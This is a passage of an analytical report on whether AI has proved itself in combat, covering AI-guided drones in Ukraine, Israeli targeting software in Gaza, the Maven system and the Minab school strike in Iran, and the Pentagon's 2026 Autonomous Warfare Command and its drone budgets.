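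The United States had a choice of suppliers because several American companies were building models of similar quality for civilian customers, which is the kind of industrial base that Ding and Dafoe think matters most. A country that gets its models from one foreign company would have no such choice. If that company or its government cut off supply during a war, the country's armed forces would be in much the same position as the Russian navy when it lost its German engines.

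## Has AI already had its combat demonstration?

AI has had one fairly clear combat demonstration, in Ukraine, where software that steers drones over the last stretch to their targets has made the drones much more likely to hit. Israel and the United States have used targeting software to attack far more targets in a day than they once could, but it is much less clear what this achieved.

To judge a demonstration, it helps to ask what result people observed, what to compare it with, how much of it came from the new capability, and who could see it. The comparison was the difficulty with U-9's sinkings in 1914, because the cruisers were obsolete. With AI, the hardest thing to judge is usually how much the software contributed, because it works inside a drone or a headquarters that would achieve something without it.

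### Ukraine: the drone and its guidance

Most of the drones that changed the fighting in Ukraine had human pilots. First-person-view drones are small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers by watching live video from an onboard camera. According to The Christian Science Monitor, they became the most common strike drones of the war, and Russia and Ukraine raised production into the millions per year. In a July 2025 account relayed by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, a Ukrainian soldier near the city of Pokrovsk said Russian drones were hitting two or three vehicles a day on one highway, so troops had to bring up supplies on foot. Large numbers of cheap drones could do this without AI.

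Jamming is the main weakness of radio-controlled drones, because a pilot who loses the signal loses the drone. With AI guidance, the pilot flies the drone towards the target, the software locks on, and the drone then steers itself even if the signal fails. Litnarovych (2026), in the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media, says the software works over the final several hundred metres. One pilot told Reuters that without the software he could not have hit what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away (*Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, 2025).

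The best figures on hit rates come from two sources. In July 2024 a Ukrainian official gave Reuters the rates for human pilots, which The Christian Science Monitor reported along with his forecast for AI. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organization, compares hit rates for drones with and without autonomous navigation.

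| Source | Drones | Share that hit |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian official, 2024 | Human-piloted, most units | 30–50% |
| Ukrainian official, 2024 | Human-piloted, new pilots | As low as 10% |
| Ukrainian official, 2024 | AI-operated (forecast) | About 80% |
| CSIS, 2025 | Without autonomous navigation | 10–20% |
| CSIS, 2025 | With autonomous navigation | 70–80% |

How much AI helps depends heavily on the success rate without it. CSIS says AI makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, which fits a starting rate of 20 per cent. From 10 per cent, the gain would be seven- or eightfold. From the 30 to 50 per cent that the official gave for most units in 2024, it would be about 1.4 to 2.7 times. The definition of success matters too. CSIS cautions that the strikes are not very precise, and that Ukrainian forces expect the drone to land within a "reasonable radius" rather than at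 a particular point on the target.

Even the smaller gain would be worth the cost. RBC-Ukraine, a news agency, reports that one guidance module costs between $50 and $100, less than a tenth of the price of a typical drone. A module that raised a unit's hit rate from 40 to 75 per cent would nearly halve the number of drones used per hit, from 2.5 to about 1.3.

However, a commander deciding what to buy may need to compare the hit rate of AI-guided drones with that of piloted drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, rather than that of jammed ones. Both sides fly these cable drones, and nobody can jam them. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) puts them at 32 per cent of Ukrainian drones and 24 per cent of Russian ones. The cable limits a drone's range, so AI guidance probably has the clearest advantage at longer distances.

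Use of the guidance has spread since CSIS collected its figures. Trench Art, a site that covers the war, dates large-scale use to 2025 on short-range drones and to 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones. Ukraine also uses it on interceptors, small drones that chase the Shahed-type attack drones Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. Varenikova (2026), reporting for the New York Times, counts dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type drones since November 2025, a small number for a war on this scale. Human pilots had been flying interceptors since August 2025, so AI did not make this kind of defence possible.

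Outside observers can see a good deal of this, since drones film their own attacks and leave wreckage. Russia has clearly noticed, and RBC-Ukraine reports that Russia is fielding drones with partly autonomous navigation. But a video of a hit doesn't show whether a pilot or software was steering at the end, so AI can easily get credit for hits that pilots made. Ljulj, Štambuk and Slapničar, in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Naval Capability Development* (2026), write that the war has "demonstrated the practical utility" of AI-enabled systems. This is true of terminal guidance but less true of weapons that find their own targets, because a person still picks the target in most of these attacks. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, which looked ahead to a race for drone swarms by 2027, noted that AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks.

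### Gaza: software that recommends targets

Israel's targeting software is harder to judge because outsiders cannot see it working. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), by US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, notes that Israel has for years used systems including Gospel and Lavender to combine intelligence and recommend targets. Gospel recommends buildings, and Lavender marks people as suspected militants.

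Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that Israel used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its new system produced 100 a day, of which Israel attacked about half. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the war. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was male, although a check had found that the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time.

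The Israeli military rejected this account, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts examined each target independently. The two sides disagree about both what the system was and how well it worked. +972 also described looser limits on civilian deaths, which would have led to more strikes whatever software the army used.

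At an error rate of 10 per cent, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been wrongly marked. Even a correct list would show only that the software could find members of Hamas quickly. Hamas still controlled part of Gaza when a ceasefire took effect in October 2025, after two years of war. So observers could learn very little from the destruction in Gaza about how useful the software had been.

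### Iran: a thousand targets in a day

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a large air and missile campaign against Iran. American forces attacked more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, by the White House's count, more than 13,000 in the first 38 days (Klare 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

They did this with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. An officer can use it to find a target, see which unit is best placed to attack, and choose the weapons and direction of attack. After a strike, it can process damage reports and produce a new list of targets within minutes. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that commanders previously had to consult eight or nine systems. Putting them on one screen is valuable, but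 much of the gain comes from connecting databases, which does not require AI.

The first day is the most famous evidence for Maven and probably the weakest. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that the US military has compiled lists of fixed targets in Iran over decades, and that its AI mainly helps to identify unknown or moving ones. A planned opening attack draws heavily on the old lists, and its size also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are in place. Later strikes on launchers and other moving targets would be better evidence about AI. American forces attacked about 340 targets a day over the 38 days, a third of the opening rate, but that average doesn't separate those strikes from the rest.

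There is also no obvious comparison group. Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary published by Foreign Policy In Focus. If that is right, few strikes were made without the system. The military also may not have the records to separate the two groups. When Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, asked about American strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, a spokesperson said the military could not tell which strikes had relied on machine learning.

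The clearest result from Iran concerned warnings to pilots. The Washington Institute reports that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, credited AI with cutting the time to get threat intelligence into the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. His claim includes a baseline, and the benefit is obvious because a warning that arrives 20 minutes late may be useless. But Conley is judging a system his own command uses, and his figures measure how quickly warnings arrived, not how many aircraft they saved.

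Less is public about accuracy. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites specialists' estimate that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Accuracy also depends heavily on conditions. In one test connected with Project Maven, developers trained an algorithm to recognize surface-to-surface missiles using images of a single missile seen at a slant. When tested on images of several missiles seen from almost directly above, it was right about 25 per cent of the time and assigned 90 per cent confidence to its wrong answers.

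### The school in Minab

The most closely examined strike of the war hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first morning. Satellite images from 2013 show the school as part of a base of the Revolutionary Guard, the military force that protects Iran's ruling system. By 2016 a fence separated them, and the school had its own entrance. The Associated Press (2026), in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, found that teachers had heard about the bombing of Tehran and were phoning parents to collect their children when the missiles struck. Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children. Iranian state media give a higher toll.

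Most reports attribute the strike to outdated intelligence. A US official told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before, but that the people developing targets did not know this. CNN's account, summarized in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), is more damning. CNN's sources said that senior officials ignored repeated warnings in the Pentagon's target-development platform to recheck old intelligence. CNN's text, carried by the television station KEYT, attributes this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. A separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the site, but its findings never reached the database.

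Other accounts put some of the blame on reliance on AI. Klare reports that, according to a preliminary military assessment, the school was on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. People who work with automated systems tend to defer to them, which researchers call automation bias. Crootof (2026) gives an older example in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*. In 1988 the combat system of the American warship *Vincennes* labelled an Iranian airliner as a fighter jet. The crew had data that contradicted the label but shot the plane down anyway, killing 290 people.

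Outlook India reported in September 2026 that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because even an internet search would have turned up the school. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators had examined whether AI models were to blame, and that Claude, then part of Maven, does not itself create targets.

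These explanations conflict less than they seem to. People recorded the site wrongly, and officials bypassed the warnings to keep up the supply of targets. If CNN's sources are right, the software worked as designed on this point. But software like Maven makes a much larger supply of targets possible, and whether officials would have rushed as much without it is unknown. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts to the Pentagon's civilian-protection office probably mattered too. A former official there told the Associated Press that the cuts had stopped work on updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other sites that forces must not attack.

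The Pentagon's investigation could settle much of this, but the Pentagon had not published the findings by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). By early July investigators had done much of the work, and US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was reviewing the results. On 24 July the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked Hegseth why the school had stayed on the target list and when the report would appear, and requested answers by 14 August. As of June, the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base (Airwars, 2026). President Donald Trump said in June that he did not think the United States was responsible. The Pentagon accepted responsibility within a month after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

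### Have drones and software changed who wins?

Skeptics had made a good case before any of this happened. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), by Antonio Calcara and four co-authors, studied the recent wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. It rejected three popular claims: that drones favour attackers, that they help weak states against strong ones, and that they make close combat obsolete. It found that drones were vulnerable to air defences and electronic warfare, and argued that air war remained a contest between hiding and finding, which rewarded forces with the skill and supporting systems to do both.

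Their evidence came mostly from larger drones, and millions of small ones have since made parts of the argument look dated. An army fights differently when drones watch every road and it has to carry supplies on foot. But the war in Ukraine supports their doubts about whether drones help attackers. StrategyPage credits Ukraine's advantage in drones with slowing, stopping and sometimes reversing Russian offensives in 2025. Ukraine, though weaker than Russia in most respects, has used drones to hold it off, but had not won the war by mid-2026.

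Iran is better evidence for the skeptics, because the United States had both better software and overwhelming firepower. *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives* (Turse, 2026) concluded in June that none of Trump's stated goals had been achieved, but Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, said American forces had met their military objectives in under forty days by degrading Iran's ability to threaten the region. Iran's supreme leader died in the opening attacks, but his son replaced him. In late November Iran was still striking American forces in the region.

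Skeptics are right that neither drones nor targeting software has yet decided a major war, but that is a very demanding test, and technologies that fail it can still make a large difference to the fighting. The U-boats failed to defeat Britain in 1917, yet they showed what submarines could do. Software can likewise make an air campaign much more efficient even when bombing cannot achieve the war's aims.

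### How to read too much into a war

*On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (2026), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, explains that military planners tend to expect too much from new weapons because people judge by the evidence in front of them and neglect what is missing. Its example is a missile interceptor briefing that shows successful tests but leaves out the decoys the interceptor hasn't been tested against. Footage of a drone hitting a tank has the same defect, because people rarely circulate footage of misses.

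People also tend to credit successes to skill and blame failures on circumstances. American officials have talked about the Iran campaign in a similar way, crediting AI with its speed, while some told The New York Times that the school strike in Minab was human error. Both statements may be true, but if the Pentagon always credits AI for successes and blames people for failures, it will never find a fault in its software. Critics made the opposite mistake when they blamed AI for the strike before there was any evidence.

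Another error is what the article calls the fallacy of the last move, the belief that a new weapon will give a lasting advantage because the enemy will not find an answer. In the early 1970s the United States put several warheads on each of its missiles and expected to keep this lead for a generation. The Soviet Union soon did the same with larger missiles that could carry more warheads, which left both sides less secure. Observers could make the same error about AI guidance in Ukraine, which counters jamming but which Russia has begun to copy. Soldiers may also learn to fool it. In an American test of software that recognized people, marines got past it by turning somersaults, hiding under cardboard boxes and walking behind a small tree.

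Some optimism is deliberate. A programme manager who admits problems may lose the budget to a rival, and a company that sells software benefits when people praise it. Stanley called Maven revolutionary at a conference that Palantir organized. He may be right, but his remarks are weaker evidence than a comparison by someone with nothing to gain.

Observers can also read too little into a war. The article accepts the common rule that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. In 1977 government auditors criticized what is now GPS because its future users had not established that they needed it. When the Gulf War began in 1991, portable receivers weighed eight kilograms and were awkward to use, but American forces now depend on GPS almost everywhere. Some AI uses that the article counts as successes would never appear in video from the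 front, such as the US Air Force's use of machine learning to predict which parts will fail on more than 3,000 aircraft.

### Is speed the right measure?

Speed matters a great deal when the target is about to move or attack. An interceptor has minutes to catch an incoming drone, and a pilot needs to know about a missile battery before flying over it. Officials make a similar argument for the whole campaign in Iran, saying that by finding new targets quickly, American forces could stop Iran from rebuilding what it had lost.

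That argument is weaker for buildings. The compound in Minab had been in the same place for more than a decade, so the military would have lost very little by waiting a day to check it. A military that targets quickly also runs out of things to attack. In July Cooper told Washington that the list of designated targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted", according to Axios, which O'Connor cites. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory". Rosen's account of wartime innovation predicts this kind of mistake.

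Accuracy would be a better measure, and improving it need not reduce effectiveness. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. As special operations forces harmed fewer civilians, a larger share of their missions succeeded. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. A military can't check the results properly if it doesn't know which of its strikes used AI.

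Even accurate strikes may not help achieve a war's aims. The closest equivalent in this war to the number of merchant ships that reached Britain in 1917 may be the number of oil tankers that get through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage out of the Persian Gulf. Nearly nine months after the first strikes, only a few tankers were trying to make the trip.

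## Are armed forces reorganizing around AI?

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new American command for drones and robots, presenting it as a response to recent advances in drone warfare, especially in Ukraine. Ukraine and Russia had already set up separate forces for unmanned systems. Combat seems to be making militaries reorganize, but the naval cases are a reason to check whether officers' careers change too. In 1917 Germany gave its submarines a mission that its admirals thought would win the war, while its officers' careers still depended on battleships.

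Five signs help show whether a force is reorganizing around a technology or only buying it: a separate command, a protected budget, a promotion path, new doctrine and a new measure of success. By the late 1920s, American naval aviators had their own budget through Moffett's bureau and a promotion path under a 1926 law, while submariners had neither. These signs show how committed a force is but not whether its judgement is good, since Moffett's airships also had a budget and a champion.

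### A command without a commander

The American military runs its operations through combatant commands, each covering a region, such as the Middle East, or a function, such as space. The army, navy and other services recruit, train and equip the troops that these commands use. Autonomous Warfare Command would be the twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities" and to both buy and use equipment, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The closest precedent is Special Operations Command, which Congress forced on the Pentagon in the 1980s and gave its own equipment budget.

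Before Hegseth proposed a drone command, the Senate Armed Services Committee had put a similar one, under a four-star officer, into its annual defence policy bill in June. *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the committee's members also considered creating a new military service or leaving the job to the existing ones. They chose a command after what one official called a "very long, very spirited" debate. Officials said that Ukraine's and Russia's new forces had influenced the idea, as had Replicator, a Pentagon initiative to field large numbers of cheap autonomous systems in under two years, which had left open who would organize and train units to use them.

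Committee staff expected the services to later take over the work of building unmanned forces, according to *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026). The command would therefore do this work only temporarily, whereas Moffett's bureau was permanent.

A team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command. Its chief executive is Owen West, a Marine Corps veteran and former energy trader who had been running the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology. His deputy, Max Strasiser, is a senior enlisted Navy SEAL who had led the development of unmanned systems for special operations. Putting an enlisted man second in charge of designing a four-star headquarters is unusual, and it suggests that Hegseth wants people who have used the equipment to have a say.

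On 30 November, West and Strasiser sent senior leaders a one-page memo with target dates (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

| Target date | What should happen |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | The services receive directions on career fields for robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | The Pentagon consults Congress on the command's powers to buy equipment and act like a service |
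| 7 January 2027 | The Pentagon sends the president its choice of commander |
| 1 October 2027 | The command reaches initial capability, meaning it can do a basic version of its job |

A new combatant command needs legislation, and the Senate committee's bill would permit one but not require it. If Congress does not act, the memo proposes that Hegseth delegate powers he already has. That would let the work start on time, but a later secretary could take the powers back, whereas no navy secretary could revoke the 1926 law.

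Each service is also setting up its own component of the command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*. The day after Hegseth's speech, Acting Army Secretary Adam Telle ordered the army to create a command for autonomous systems, and he put one office in charge of buying the most important of those systems. He did not name a leader, according to Scanlon (2026), in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*. The army is converting an existing command to make the new one, as Myers (2026) reports in *Army converts Futures and Concepts Command to Futures and Autonomy Command*. Conversion is quicker than starting from nothing, but some of the same people may do much the same work under a new name.

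### One-time money

The drone budget is the weakest part of the American effort. For the 2027 fiscal year, the Pentagon asked Congress for $1.15 trillion in its annual budget and another $350 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets a party with a bare majority pass a spending bill alone. Most of the $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, then the Pentagon's main drone organization, was in the reconciliation request, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Big Bet on Reconciliation Sparks Lawmaker Concerns*. When Representative Ronny Jackson asked Hegseth in April how he would pay for the group if the reconciliation bill failed, Hegseth offered no backup plan.

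In July House lawmakers unveiled a reconciliation bill with $60 billion for defence, $290 billion less than requested (Hadley 2026, *House Unveils $60B Reconciliation Bill*). In October Hegseth was still seeking about $50 billion through reconciliation for autonomous and robotic systems, five-sixths of the House figure, and called it a one-time investment (Oliverio 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). The new command's start-up money was also to come through reconciliation, and the bill's passage was in doubt in late October (Myers 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*).

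Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, said reconciliation money suits technology that changes quickly, because the Pentagon can spend it over as long as five years, while regular money usually expires after two or three. A force that bought a million drones at once might find many useless by the time it fought. But Seamus Daniels, a budget analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, noted that the Pentagon planned to spend all $150 billion from the previous year's reconciliation law in a single year, so it was not using the flexibility Hurst cited.

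The Senate Appropriations Committee disagreed with Hegseth about one-time money. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee wrote that progress on drones and other priorities depends on steady annual increases and will not come from "one-time infusions of cash alone". Its bill moves nearly $69 billion that the administration had requested as one-time spending into regular funding, according to the committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. The $69 billion covers much more than drones, including $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile defence programme. If Congress passes the bill, some of the drone money will probably become easier to renew.

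Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in June that if budget reconciliation failed, the Pentagon would have to decide how many costly traditional weapons it was "willing to sacrifice" for cheap autonomous ones, according to Freedberg (2026), in *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*. Cutting fighters or tanks to pay for drones would be the clearest evidence of reorganization. The Pentagon's request avoided that choice because the reconciliation money would have funded 14 more F-35 fighters as well as the drones.

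The Pentagon's request for its Drone Dominance programme, which Oliverio puts at $53.6 billion, shows what the money is for.

| Purpose | Billions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unmanned systems | 16.9 | 32% |
| Defences against drones | 14.4 | 27% |
| Supplying forces under attack | 13.5 | 25% |
| Collaborative autonomy, meaning drones that work together | 4.5 | 8% |
| Institutional systems and personnel | 4.3 | 8% |

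Only the last row is direct spending on people and institutions. Its share isn't necessarily too low, since hardware is expensive and training budgets elsewhere may help. But the naval cases suggest that reorganization usually fails at the level of people and institutions.

### Careers, doctrine and the cost exchange

Hegseth seems to understand the importance of careers. In September he told an audience of junior officers and enlisted leaders that each military department would phase in new occupational specialties, because the military needed "career paths for a new generation of autonomous warfighters". The navy had already created a robotics specialty for enlisted sailors in 2024, which it described as "small and selective" at first (Correll, 2024, *Navy introduces new robotics warfare rating*).

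These job categories are only the start of a promotion path. Enlisted specialists can become very good at operating drone boats without commanding a squadron of them. A rule comparable to the 1926 law might require the commander of Autonomous Warfare Command, or of a drone unit at sea, to have served with drones. The deadline for giving the services directions on robotics careers passed only on 4 December, so it is too early to know whether they will adopt such a rule.

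The navy has done the most visible work on doctrine. On 24 September, six days before Hegseth's speech, it opened a centre in Virginia under Rear Admiral Melvin Smith to write doctrine and tactics for robotic systems and to certify crews, according to Seapower Magazine's *U.S. Navy Establishes Robotic and Autonomous Systems Warfighting Development Center* (2026). A separate manager controls the budget, technical standards and buying. The navy expects the centre and the manager to exchange results quickly, which Moffett's single bureau had less need to do.

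The Pentagon also has Task Force Easy, a new unit that develops small attack drones and ground robots and works out tactics for them. Its commander, Colonel Michael Penn, said "We're slower, less effective" and that the US did not adapt new technology as fast as its enemies (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. military debuts new Task Force Easy*).

Penn wants the military to pursue "adaptation dominance", meaning it should learn and update its equipment faster than an enemy can. West and Strasiser's memo gives the command a different test, "winning the cost exchange". A force wins the exchange when its weapons cost less than what the enemy loses to them or spends to stop them. A cheap attack drone can win it without reaching its target if the defender shoots it down with an expensive missile.

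Both measures are better than the number of drones, which Hegseth still uses. He told the same army conference that the Pentagon would soon be dealing with hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones, and millions in later years. But a force can come out ahead in the cost exchange and still lose the war, much as Germany's U-boats nearly met their targets in 1917 without defeating Britain. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026), a guide to the annual defence policy bill, reports that lawmakers have asked the Pentagon for ways to measure success.

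Hegseth named Project Agincourt after the 1415 battle in which a smaller English army beat a French one. He credited a new technology, the longbow, with defeating the "legacy armor" of the French. Vincent points out that France eventually won the war. The longbow also wasn't new, since English archers had used it to win at Crécy almost seventy years earlier. It was cheap to make, but shooting it well took years of practice, and English kings ordered men to practise on holidays. Agincourt is a better argument for training and keeping drone crews than for buying cheap weapons in bulk.

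### Ukraine, Russia and China

Ukraine set up its Unmanned Systems Forces as a separate branch of its armed forces in 2024, and Russia began its own in 2025. Both countries already knew from combat what drones could do to their armies.

Ukraine shows clearer signs of reorganization than the United States does. It has a separate branch and a new measure of success. Ukrainian drone units earn points for hits confirmed on video and exchange them for new equipment, so the most successful units get more to fight with. As with any such measure, crews may go after targets that score well on video and neglect ones that matter more. The war has also sped up promotion. In June 2025, Ukraine gave command of the branch to Robert Brovdi, a grain trader before the war who had built up one of the country's best drone units.

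These changes may not last. The German navy was already planning in 1917 where to lay up its submarines after the war. Ukraine has a much stronger reason to keep its drones, because Russia will still be next door. But many of the people who run Ukraine's drone units are wartime volunteers, and officers who make their careers in peacetime will decide what happens to the force. Nobody yet knows how well drone officers will do among them.

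Russia has copied the separate branch and has a drone centre called Rubikon that both fights and trains other units. Less is public about its officers' careers or how it measures success. A separate branch can protect a new capability from other commanders in a rigid army, or it can let those commanders leave that capability to someone else.

China is a useful case for the argument over whether combat or organization comes first, because its armed forces have a doctrine for AI but have not fought a major war since 1979. Chinese military writers expect the present era of networked warfare to be followed by "intelligentized warfare", in which AI is used throughout command, weapons and logistics. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon. In April 2024 China dissolved its Strategic Support Force, which had combined space, cyber and electronic warfare since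 the end of 2015, and replaced it with separate forces for space, cyberspace and information networks. Military AI depends on good networks and data, but none of the three new forces is an AI or drone command.

Hu Bo, who directs a maritime strategy centre at Peking University, argues in *AI and the future of sea power* (2026) that reorganization matters as much as the technology. He writes that "a vast military organisation" stands between advanced technology and success in combat. He thinks the winners of earlier military revolutions were often the countries that best fitted their equipment to their doctrine and organization, rather than those with the best equipment. He expects submarines to stop attacking directly and become command posts for underwater drones, and compares this with the shift from battleships to carriers.

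That shift fits the comparison less well than Hu suggests. Battleship officers lost their place to aviators, whereas Chinese submarine officers would keep their ships and gain drones to command, which they may well prefer. If the drones eventually make crewed submarines unnecessary, the officers will have the same reason to object that battleship admirals had.

Hu is a scholar writing in a magazine published by a state shipbuilder's research institute. His article is evidence that participants in the Chinese debate take organization seriously, but not that the navy has changed its career paths or budgets. China's published doctrine is ahead of what outsiders can confirm about its practice, as was also true of several air forces in the 1930s.

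### What holds adoption back

Military procurement is slow even when Congress is willing. The Senate appropriators complained of the "lagging pace" of procuring new technology and of the "slow and incomplete" use of battlefield lessons in American training and doctrine. According to Field, lawmakers also say that the Pentagon has not used flexible buying powers it already has. If they are right, new legal powers for a drone command will help less than its supporters hope.

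In December 2025 the US Army announced a $1 billion programme to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years, at roughly $2,900 each. It expected tens of thousands to arrive in 2026 and hundreds of thousands by 2027. Russia and Ukraine make millions a year. The United States isn't losing thousands of drones a day, so it doesn't need to match Ukrainian production in peacetime, but it needs factories that could expand quickly and enough drones for ordinary units to train with.

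Replicator had already fallen behind schedule. The Pentagon announced the program in August 2023 and promised thousands of systems within two years, but press accounts at the deadline put deliveries in the hundreds. It then became part of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which became Joint Task Force-Autonomous Warfare in 2026. Each change may have been sensible, but people who have worked under three names in three years have had little time to build the kind of experience that made Moffett's bureau effective.

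Drone boats have had worse trouble. Reuters reported in August 2025 that one boat stalled during a navy test off California the month before, and another ran into it and over its deck. In a separate accident, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. The Pentagon paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with one of the software suppliers. By June 2026, House lawmakers were pressing the navy to deploy the boats faster and to produce a clear strategy for them (Williams 2026, *House lawmakers want the Navy to deploy drone boats faster*). Accidents in trials are normal, and Moffett accepted plenty of them, but he had a steady budget that let him keep learning from them.

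Testing could become a bigger problem if the new command succeeds. One Senate official said the command should have its own powers to buy and test equipment. That would shorten the delay between a crew finding a fault and somebody fixing it, but the people who bought a drone would also judge whether it worked. The Bureau of Ordnance was in that position with the Mark 14 torpedo, and it blamed the submarine captains for months. The Senate committee's bill would require a central record of incidents, as well as reviews of autonomous weapons and AI that cover testing and human judgement. An outside record of failures would be a good safeguard if the Pentagon reported to it honestly. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington research organization, thinks lawmakers want a similar reporting rule in the House bill because the Pentagon resists oversight.

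Poor data makes testing harder. The navy's new centre is supposed to collect results from trials and exercises and return them to developers, which is the right idea. But the military may not have recorded which of its past strikes relied on AI. If it didn't, some of the most valuable results never reached a database.

Commanders also have to decide how far to trust these systems. Hu thinks navies hesitate to let autonomous weapons attack freely because the sea is hard to sense and interpret, a mistake could start a wider conflict, and nobody is sure who would be responsible. Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first head of the Pentagon's earlier AI centre, said in June that a human must remain the "final decider". This caution slows adoption, but some of it is justified. At Minab, officials trusted old intelligence too much, and faster software would have given them even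 less time to question it.

The services' own interests are harder to document than the boat accidents, because officers seldom admit to protecting a budget. A drone command would compete with the services for money and their best drone officers. The services might then leave drones to the command and lose their own advocates for them, as the Royal Navy did when its aviators moved to the RAF. Separate components in each service should reduce that risk, since the army and navy will keep their own drone officers. But components can also let each service do as it likes under a joint name.

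### AI outside the drone command

According to West and Strasiser's memo, Autonomous Warfare Command's mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". People will remotely pilot many of these. Only about a twelfth of the Drone Dominance request is for software that lets drones work together, though some of the other money will surely also buy AI guidance. A military could create an excellent drone command and still plan its operations, sort its intelligence and run its logistics as it did in 2020.

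The Chief Digital and AI Office is responsible for the rest of the Pentagon's AI. The Pentagon created it in late 2021 by combining several organizations, including Project Maven and its earlier AI centre, according to DefenseScoop. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in official documents, and the Pentagon renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, but the new name does not mean that the Pentagon has a new kind of AI. Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, said that its existing programmes would continue without interruption.

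It is less clear who runs those programmes. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's website used to list its senior officials, but by late November named only Stanley and his deputy. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who directed the Maven Smart System, the targeting and command software that American forces used in Iran. A source told Vincent that Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer directed it and that several other senior posts were empty. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, said that who runs a programme like Maven "isn't a minor detail". This may be normal disruption during a reorganization, but an office with empty posts is poorly placed to persuade army and navy commanders to change how they work.

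Yet military use of Maven grew quickly in 2026. Pentagon leaders have directed that it become a programme of record, an established programme with its own place in the budget. Maven is therefore better protected than most of the drone effort, although it lacks its own command and nobody will say who directs it.

The five signs suit drones better than they suit software that spreads through every headquarters. If Ding and Dafoe are right that AI resembles electricity, changes in how headquarters work may be better evidence of reorganization than a separate command, since navies didn't need a separate command for electricity. The House has started to treat such software as a separate subject, with an amendment to its defence bill that would extend the Pentagon's policy to AI systems that recommend targets or influence decisions about using force.

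### Real change or new offices?

The table applies the signs to the cases with the most public evidence. The entries are rough judgements as of early December 2026.

| Sign | American drones | Ukrainian drones | American AI software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate command | Announced, but it has no commander and no law behind it | Yes, since 2024 | A Pentagon office with unfilled posts |
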